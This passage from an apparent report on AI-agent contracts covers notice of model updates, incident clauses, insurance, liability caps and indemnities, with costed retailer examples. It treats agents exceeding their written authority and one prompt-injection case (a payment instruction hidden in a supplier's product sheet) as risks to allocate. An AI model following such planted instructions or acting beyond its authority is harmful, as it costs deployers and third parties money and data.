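None of this is direct evidence that a contract term has changed what a provider or deployer spends on safety. Gray Swan, Lee and colleagues, and Palumbo and colleagues measured how agents behave. Tsoy and Laufer and colleagues calculated what companies would do if they maximised profit. Direct evidence would require comparing a company's safety spending before and after its contract changed, or comparing spending at similar companies with different contract terms.

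The copyright indemnities of 2023 offer one way to test whether contract terms affect how much care a provider takes. OpenAI accepted uncapped liability for infringing output that November. If the terms matter, it should then have spent more on removing duplicate texts from its training data and on filtering copied passages. But copyright owners were already suing AI developers, so spending might have risen anyway. Researchers would need to see OpenAI's internal budgets and compare its spending with that of a developer that faced similar lawsuits but gave its customers no indemnity.

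Deployers should be easier to study, because some contracts and insurance policies require or reward precautions that leave records. Microsoft could count how many customers switched on a copyright filter after it became a condition of the indemnity. An insurer could compare customers' refund limits before and after it began offering lower premiums for them. The test reports Microsoft requires would be less useful, because customers have to hand them over only when they face a claim, and most never do.

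## Drafting terms that reward prevention

No direct evidence yet shows that a better contract makes an agent safer, so a buyer should start with the changes that burden the provider least, which are promises to run tests, disclose known failures and warn customers about updates. Promises to pay for damage are worth more but are much harder to get.

### Where the advice comes from

The fullest public draft is a model agreement that the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a US trade group, released in July 2026. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, presents the agreement, which is written for customers and has fallback wording for many clauses in case the provider rejects the first version. Six of the nine co-authors work for large companies such as Caterpillar and Capital One.

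Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) is also written for customers. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) offers its clauses as a starting point for both sides, although its practical tips are for the customer. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) is about hiring an integrator, a firm that builds agents from other companies' tools. Shelkey, who heads the technology contracts practice at the law firm Morgan Lewis, writes for both buyers and sellers in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026).

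| Guidance | Main recommendations | What it reports from practice |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge and colleagues | Accuracy targets, notice of model changes, 24-hour notice of incidents | The objections that customers should expect |
| Clifford Chance | Higher caps, wider indemnities and audit rights in high-value deals | Suppliers usually sell agents "as is" |
| Mayer Brown, February | A warranty that the agent stays within its authority, and an indemnity if it doesn't | Contracts are moving towards outsourcing-style terms, but AI providers argue that they can't offer even a warranty that the product matches its documentation |
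| Mayer Brown, June | More risk for whichever party controls a decision | Integrators often resist broad guarantees of how agents behave |
| Shelkey | Terms that fit the specific use | More deals include benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and duties to fix poor results |

Shelkey and Mayer Brown's February article both report that contracts are starting to change, but neither says how many contracts have changed. Law firms earn money from negotiating contracts, so they have some reason to find standard terms inadequate. The order of the clauses below is therefore an estimate, based on what providers already offer, the objections lawyers expect and how much each clause could cost.

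### Tests, known failures and notice of updates

A provider that won't promise a correct answer every time may still promise to take certain steps before it releases an update:

> Before changing the model that Customer uses, Provider will run the tests in Schedule 1 and give Customer the results and details of any serious failure Provider knows about. Provider will give 30 days' notice of the change, and Customer may keep the old version for 90 days afterwards. Urgent security fixes may take effect immediately.

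Notice of model changes is probably the easiest term to get, since OpenAI already promised it in its 2025 agreement for updates that materially reduced functionality. Bridge and colleagues ask for notice of any material change, including a change to the model a vendor's product uses. They also want customers to be able to keep a version for 12 months, but expect providers to object to the cost of maintaining old versions.

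Under this clause, a provider that skips a test breaks the contract, so the retailer doesn't have to prove negligence. The retailer can also take more care after an update, for example by lowering its refund limit for the first week.

The clause fails if the tests are too easy, so the retailer should choose some of them. A provider could also disclose hundreds of minor failures and later argue that the retailer had known about the one that mattered. It would help to ask the provider to rank failures by seriousness. If the provider skips a test, the retailer would still have to show that the test would have caught the fault. A fixed credit for each missed test, such as one month's fees, removes the need to prove this.

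Promises about results are harder to agree on. Bridge and colleagues suggest limiting them to tasks the parties can measure and accepting that accuracy is statistical. Mayer Brown gives the example of processing 99% of invoices correctly. For a retailer with 200 refunds a day at an average of $50, a 99% accuracy standard would still allow 730 wrong refunds a year, totaling $36,500. The choice of test cases matters as much, and the model agreement leaves blank the schedule that would define them.

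### Incident notices and logs

> Each party will tell the other within 24 hours of finding signs that the agent has made wrong payments, disclosed personal data or exceeded its written authority. Giving notice is not an admission of fault. Both parties will keep records of the agent's inputs, actions and model version for two years, and will share those needed to investigate.

The model agreement also starts with a 24-hour deadline for notice. Its fallback is 72 hours from the provider's confirmation of the incident, so a slow investigation would delay the notice. Its definition of an AI security incident includes attacks and leaks of personal data, but probably not a run of wrong refunds. The retailer should therefore list wrong payments in the clause.

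One retailer's warning can protect the others. If a bad update costs 100 retailers $75,000 each per day, withdrawing it a day sooner saves them $7.5 million. But a provider that has to report any failures it finds may not look as hard for them, so the contract should also require it to monitor for failures.

Mayer Brown lists the records a customer should be able to see, including the agent's instructions, its tool use and the model version. Clifford Chance points out that the customer may have to explain the agent's behaviour to a regulator, even though older contracts give the customer no right to those records. The retailer should keep its own payment logs, because the provider may never see whether a refund went through. Both sides should remove any shopper details the investigation doesn't need.

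### Protection through an intermediary

If the retailer buys a finished agent from a software vendor, the model provider's promises reach it only if the vendor passes them on:

> Vendor will name its model supplier and summarise the protection the supplier gives it. If a fault in the model harms Customer, Vendor will claim under that protection and pay Customer its share. If Vendor has lost the protection through its own breach, Vendor will pay that share itself.

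The first sentence should be fairly easy to agree on, because it mainly requires disclosure. Bridge and colleagues ask for something similar, as far as the vendor's own contract permits. The last sentence gives the vendor a reason to keep filters on and meet the provider's other conditions. The retailer still bears most of its loss, so it also has a reason to set its own limits.

A vendor may recover very little from the model provider to pass on to its customers. Suppose the vendor pays the provider $500,000 a year and serves 50 retailers, and their contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees. If an update harms all 50 retailers, they receive an average of at most $10,000 each. The provider might also argue that the vendor itself lost nothing, so the contract should state that losses to the vendor's customers count as the vendor's own.

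### Insurance requirements

> Each party will hold at least $2 million of insurance that expressly covers financial loss and privacy claims caused by AI agents. Each party will show the other its policy wording every year and report any new AI exclusion within ten days.

The law firm Honigman asks what a vendor's indemnity is worth without adequate insurance behind it. A small vendor's indemnity may be worth almost nothing. A certificate showing $2 million of ordinary cover wouldn't prove that the vendor's insurance is adequate, because Ropes & Gray, another law firm, notes that insurers didn't design the usual business policies for AI and that cover varies between policies.

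As with other insurance, an insurance requirement makes companies more careful only if safer ones pay less. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC, which tests agents by trying to make them fail, bases its prices on how safe a system is. The requirement could shut out careful small vendors that can't find a policy.

### A separate cap for agent failures

A higher general cap is a lot to ask for. Common Paper, which publishes standard contracts, finds that 96% of software-as-a-service agreements set the cap at one times fees. But Mayer Brown notes that integration contracts often have "super caps", meaning higher limits for particular kinds of loss. The retailer could ask for one that applies only to its agent:

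> If the agent makes payments or discloses data against the written instructions in Schedule 2, Provider will pay Customer's losses above $250,000, up to a total payment of $1.5 million a year. These losses include wrong payments and third-party claims, but not lost profit. This clause applies whether or not Provider was careless, and the $1.5 million limit is separate from the general cap.

Under this clause, the retailer that pays $300,000 a year and loses $5.0 million would recover the full $1.5 million from the provider, because its wrong refunds and its customers' claims come to $3.4 million, well above the $250,000 deductible. The retailer would bear the other $3.5 million, including all of its lost profit. If the clause left out third-party claims, the provider would pay only $150,000.

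Suppose the provider has 100 such retailers, each with a 2% chance of this loss every year. Each retailer can spend $20,000 a year on a refund limit, restricted access to records and spot checks, which together cut its chance of a loss by one percentage point. The provider can spend $6,000 a year per retailer on better testing of updates, which cuts that chance by another half a percentage point. The table assumes that every loss qualifies and that testing brings the provider neither higher prices nor a better reputation.

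| Terms | Provider pays | Retailer pays | Yearly saving to the retailer from its $20,000 controls | Yearly saving to the provider from its $6,000 test | Total yearly cost per retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | Nothing | $5.0 million | $50,000 | Nothing | $70,000 |
| Warranty with the ordinary cap | $0.3 million | $4.7 million | $47,000 | $1,500 | $70,000 |
| Agent-failure clause | $1.5 million | $3.5 million | $35,000 | $7,500 | $51,000 |
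| Provider pays everything | $5.0 million | Nothing | Nothing | $25,000 | $81,000 |

The last column adds the expected losses to the cost of whichever precautions the companies would choose. The agent-failure clause is the only one that makes both precautions worth buying. Full cover is worse than the standard terms because the retailer drops its controls.

The clause discourages some useful precautions. Suppose a weekend monitor costs the retailer $8,000 a year and prevents $10,000 of expected loss. Under the clause, the retailer keeps only $7,000 of that saving, so it would cancel the monitor unless the contract required it.

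The deductible makes no difference to a loss this large, because the cap already limits what the provider pays. It matters for smaller losses. If the agent had made only $400,000 in wrong refunds, the provider would pay $150,000 and the retailer $250,000. The contract should state that the deductible doesn't reduce the cap, or the provider could argue that it owes at most $1.25 million.

The deductible also weakens the retailer's incentive to limit large losses. Once covered losses pass $250,000, the provider pays for each further dollar until they reach $1.75 million. If the retailer notices wrong refunds at that point, switching off the agent reduces its own profit and mainly saves the provider money. A better clause would make the provider pay half of covered losses between $250,000 and $3.25 million. The provider would still pay $1.5 million here, but the retailer would have a reason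 to stop the agent sooner.

The amounts also need to suit the customer. A $250,000 deductible would leave the smaller retailer with all of its $190,000 loss. If the amounts were scaled to the retailer's $60,000 in fees, the deductible would be $50,000 and the cap $300,000. The provider would then pay $100,000 of the $150,000 in wrong refunds.

### An indemnity for actions nobody requested

The hardest promise to get is probably an indemnity for what the agent does on its own:

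> If a third party brings a claim over an agent action that nobody requested or approved and that broke Customer's written instructions, Provider will defend Customer and pay any judgment. Customer must keep the safeguards in Schedule 2 switched on. A lapse removes this protection only to the extent that it caused the harm.

Mayer Brown suggests a similar indemnity, with exceptions for the customer's configuration mistakes, its faulty data and actions its staff explicitly approved. These exceptions are reasonable, but "misconfiguration" is too vague. After an accident, the provider could claim that the retailer misconfigured the system by not setting some limit. With a list of required safeguards, the retailer knows in advance what it has to do.

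If this indemnity had no cap, the provider would pay the customers' $3.0 million and leave the retailer with its own $2.0 million loss. The retailer's controls would then save it $20,000 a year, exactly what they cost. The safeguard condition corrects this by making a retailer that drops the controls pay the customers itself in the half of accidents that the controls would have prevented. Dropping them would raise the retailer's expected loss from $20,000 to $70,000 a year, and the $50,000 difference equals the controls' total savings for all parties. The condition is fairer than removing the whole indemnity for any lapse, but the parties may argue about which accidents the controls would have prevented.

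The contract also needs to define "requested." If a stranger hides a payment instruction in a supplier's product sheet and the agent follows it, the provider could argue that someone requested the payment. The exception for approved actions could also lead a provider to make its agent ask for approval constantly, so that a tired clerk approves a bad action and the deployer becomes liable. A limit on how often the agent may ask would reduce that risk.

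The contract must also state which indemnity takes priority, because the retailer's existing promise to cover claims about its data could leave it paying for the same losses the provider agreed to cover. In the model agreement, the customer doesn't have to cover losses to the extent that they arise from the provider's breach. That exception makes a promise to test updates more valuable, because a provider that skipped the test might lose its right to repayment.

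### Vendors that already put money behind an agent

The software company Intercom promises $1 million to customers in a special programme if its customer-service agent, Fin, resolves less than 65% of their conversations. Customers need more than 250,000 conversations a month to qualify, and Fin resolves 76% on average, so the promise is less risky for Intercom than it sounds.

The guarantee covers poor performance but not the harm caused by a mistake. An agent that granted every refund might still resolve many conversations. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) also lets new customers get their money back in the first 90 days, but only what they spent on Fin, up to $1 million. Intercom's *Service Level Agreement* counts Fin as working when it can generate text responses, so wrong refunds wouldn't count as downtime.

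Other companies rely on insurers. ElevenLabs had its voice agents certified so that customers could insure against errors such as wrong information. Armilla's cover includes a warranty that pays if a chatbot causes a financial loss by operating outside agreed limits. Michael Giuliano of the risk firm McGill and Partners told GARP, an association of risk managers, that under ordinary professional liability cover the customer would have to sue the technology provider first. These arrangements help the customer, but they make the vendor more careful only if its premiums or certification depend on good tests.

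Researchers have also proposed an open-source standard for financial protection against agents' errors. T54 publishes the standard, and its founder, Chandler Fang, told Fortune (2026) that the financial system can currently only pass all liability back to a human.

A buyer could avoid much of the drafting by paying for a finished service. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) suggests that the vendor run the agent itself and take responsibility for the quality of the work, as an outsourcing company does for its staff. The retailer would pay for correctly handled refunds, and the vendor would set most of the limits. This suits routine work, but the retailer would still need to supply accurate order records and would know less about how the agent works.

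### Proving the cause

Morgan Lewis (2026) describes a possible dispute over a hotel booking in which the hotel blames the booking platform's outdated information, the platform blames the AI vendor, and the vendor blames the customer's configuration or an unclear prompt. A provider facing a $1.5 million payment would have a strong incentive to make the vendor's argument.

In the example with 100 retailers, the provider's test costs $6,000 per retailer and saves the provider $7,500 per retailer, but only if every valid claim succeeds. If fewer than four in five succeed, the test costs more than it saves.

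The parties can often test whether an update caused a loss by rerunning a sample of orders on the old and new versions, with the same instructions and records. If the old version wrongly refunds 1% of them and the new one 40%, the update is very likely the cause. The contract could then hold that the update caused the loss unless the provider proves otherwise. For this test, the provider has to keep the old version, and the parties have to repeat the runs because a model's answers vary.

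Other cases will remain difficult, such as when a model misreads an ambiguous refund policy and both the model and the policy contribute to the loss. Mayer Brown recommends requiring a root-cause analysis before an integrator can blame the customer for a missed target. A contract could assign that analysis to an independent expert and split the loss equally when the expert can't separate the causes.

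### Buyers without bargaining power

A small retailer probably can't negotiate these terms. Clifford Chance accepts that better terms may not be available for off-the-shelf tools, but it expects suppliers to offer more as adoption grows. Software buyers show small signs of gaining influence. According to Common Paper, the share of contracts that cap liability at half the fees fell from 7% in 2024 to 2.5% in 2026.

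Until better terms are available, the retailer's best protection is its own refund limit, because it can set one without anyone's consent. The retailer can also buy insurance. According to Bacudo, the events that trigger cover under Cowbell's policy for small businesses include unstable behaviour and model drift (a gradual change in how a model performs). Either trigger might help after a bad update, but the retailer should check whether the policy excludes faults in the underlying model.

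Public buyers can do more. A government department could put the testing and incident clauses in its invitation to tender, so that every bidder had to price them, and then publish the terms the winner accepted. Small companies could cite those terms in their own negotiations, and a provider that had already built the tests could offer them to other customers cheaply. The department shouldn't demand unlimited liability, because that might leave it with very few bidders.

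### Higher prices

Providers would pass on much of the cost. With both precautions in place, the agent-failure clause would cost the provider an average of $7,500 a year per retailer in payments and $6,000 in testing. If the provider charged the retailer for both, the retailer's $300,000 bill would rise by $13,500, or 4.5%. But its expected loss would fall from $50,000 to $17,500, leaving it $19,000 better off.

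A company that uses the model to tag photographs would gain almost nothing from the clause. The provider could therefore sell it as an option, at a lower price for customers with a refund limit. The riskiest customers would be the most eager to buy it, so the provider would have to check their safeguards first.

A more serious objection is that many retailers could suffer losses at once. If one update harmed all 100 retailers, the provider would owe $150 million, five times what the retailers together pay it in a year. It would reasonably want a limit on its total payments for a single event. With a $30 million limit, each retailer would get only $300,000, and the better test would no longer be worth its cost to the provider. If all the losses came from shared updates, the limit would have to be at least $120 million for the test to remain worth its cost.

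The provider can also reduce this exposure by releasing updates in stages. If it sent each update to five retailers first and the fault appeared before the wider release, it would owe at most $7.5 million. Under its standard terms it would owe nothing either way, so the clause gives it a strong new reason to stage its releases.
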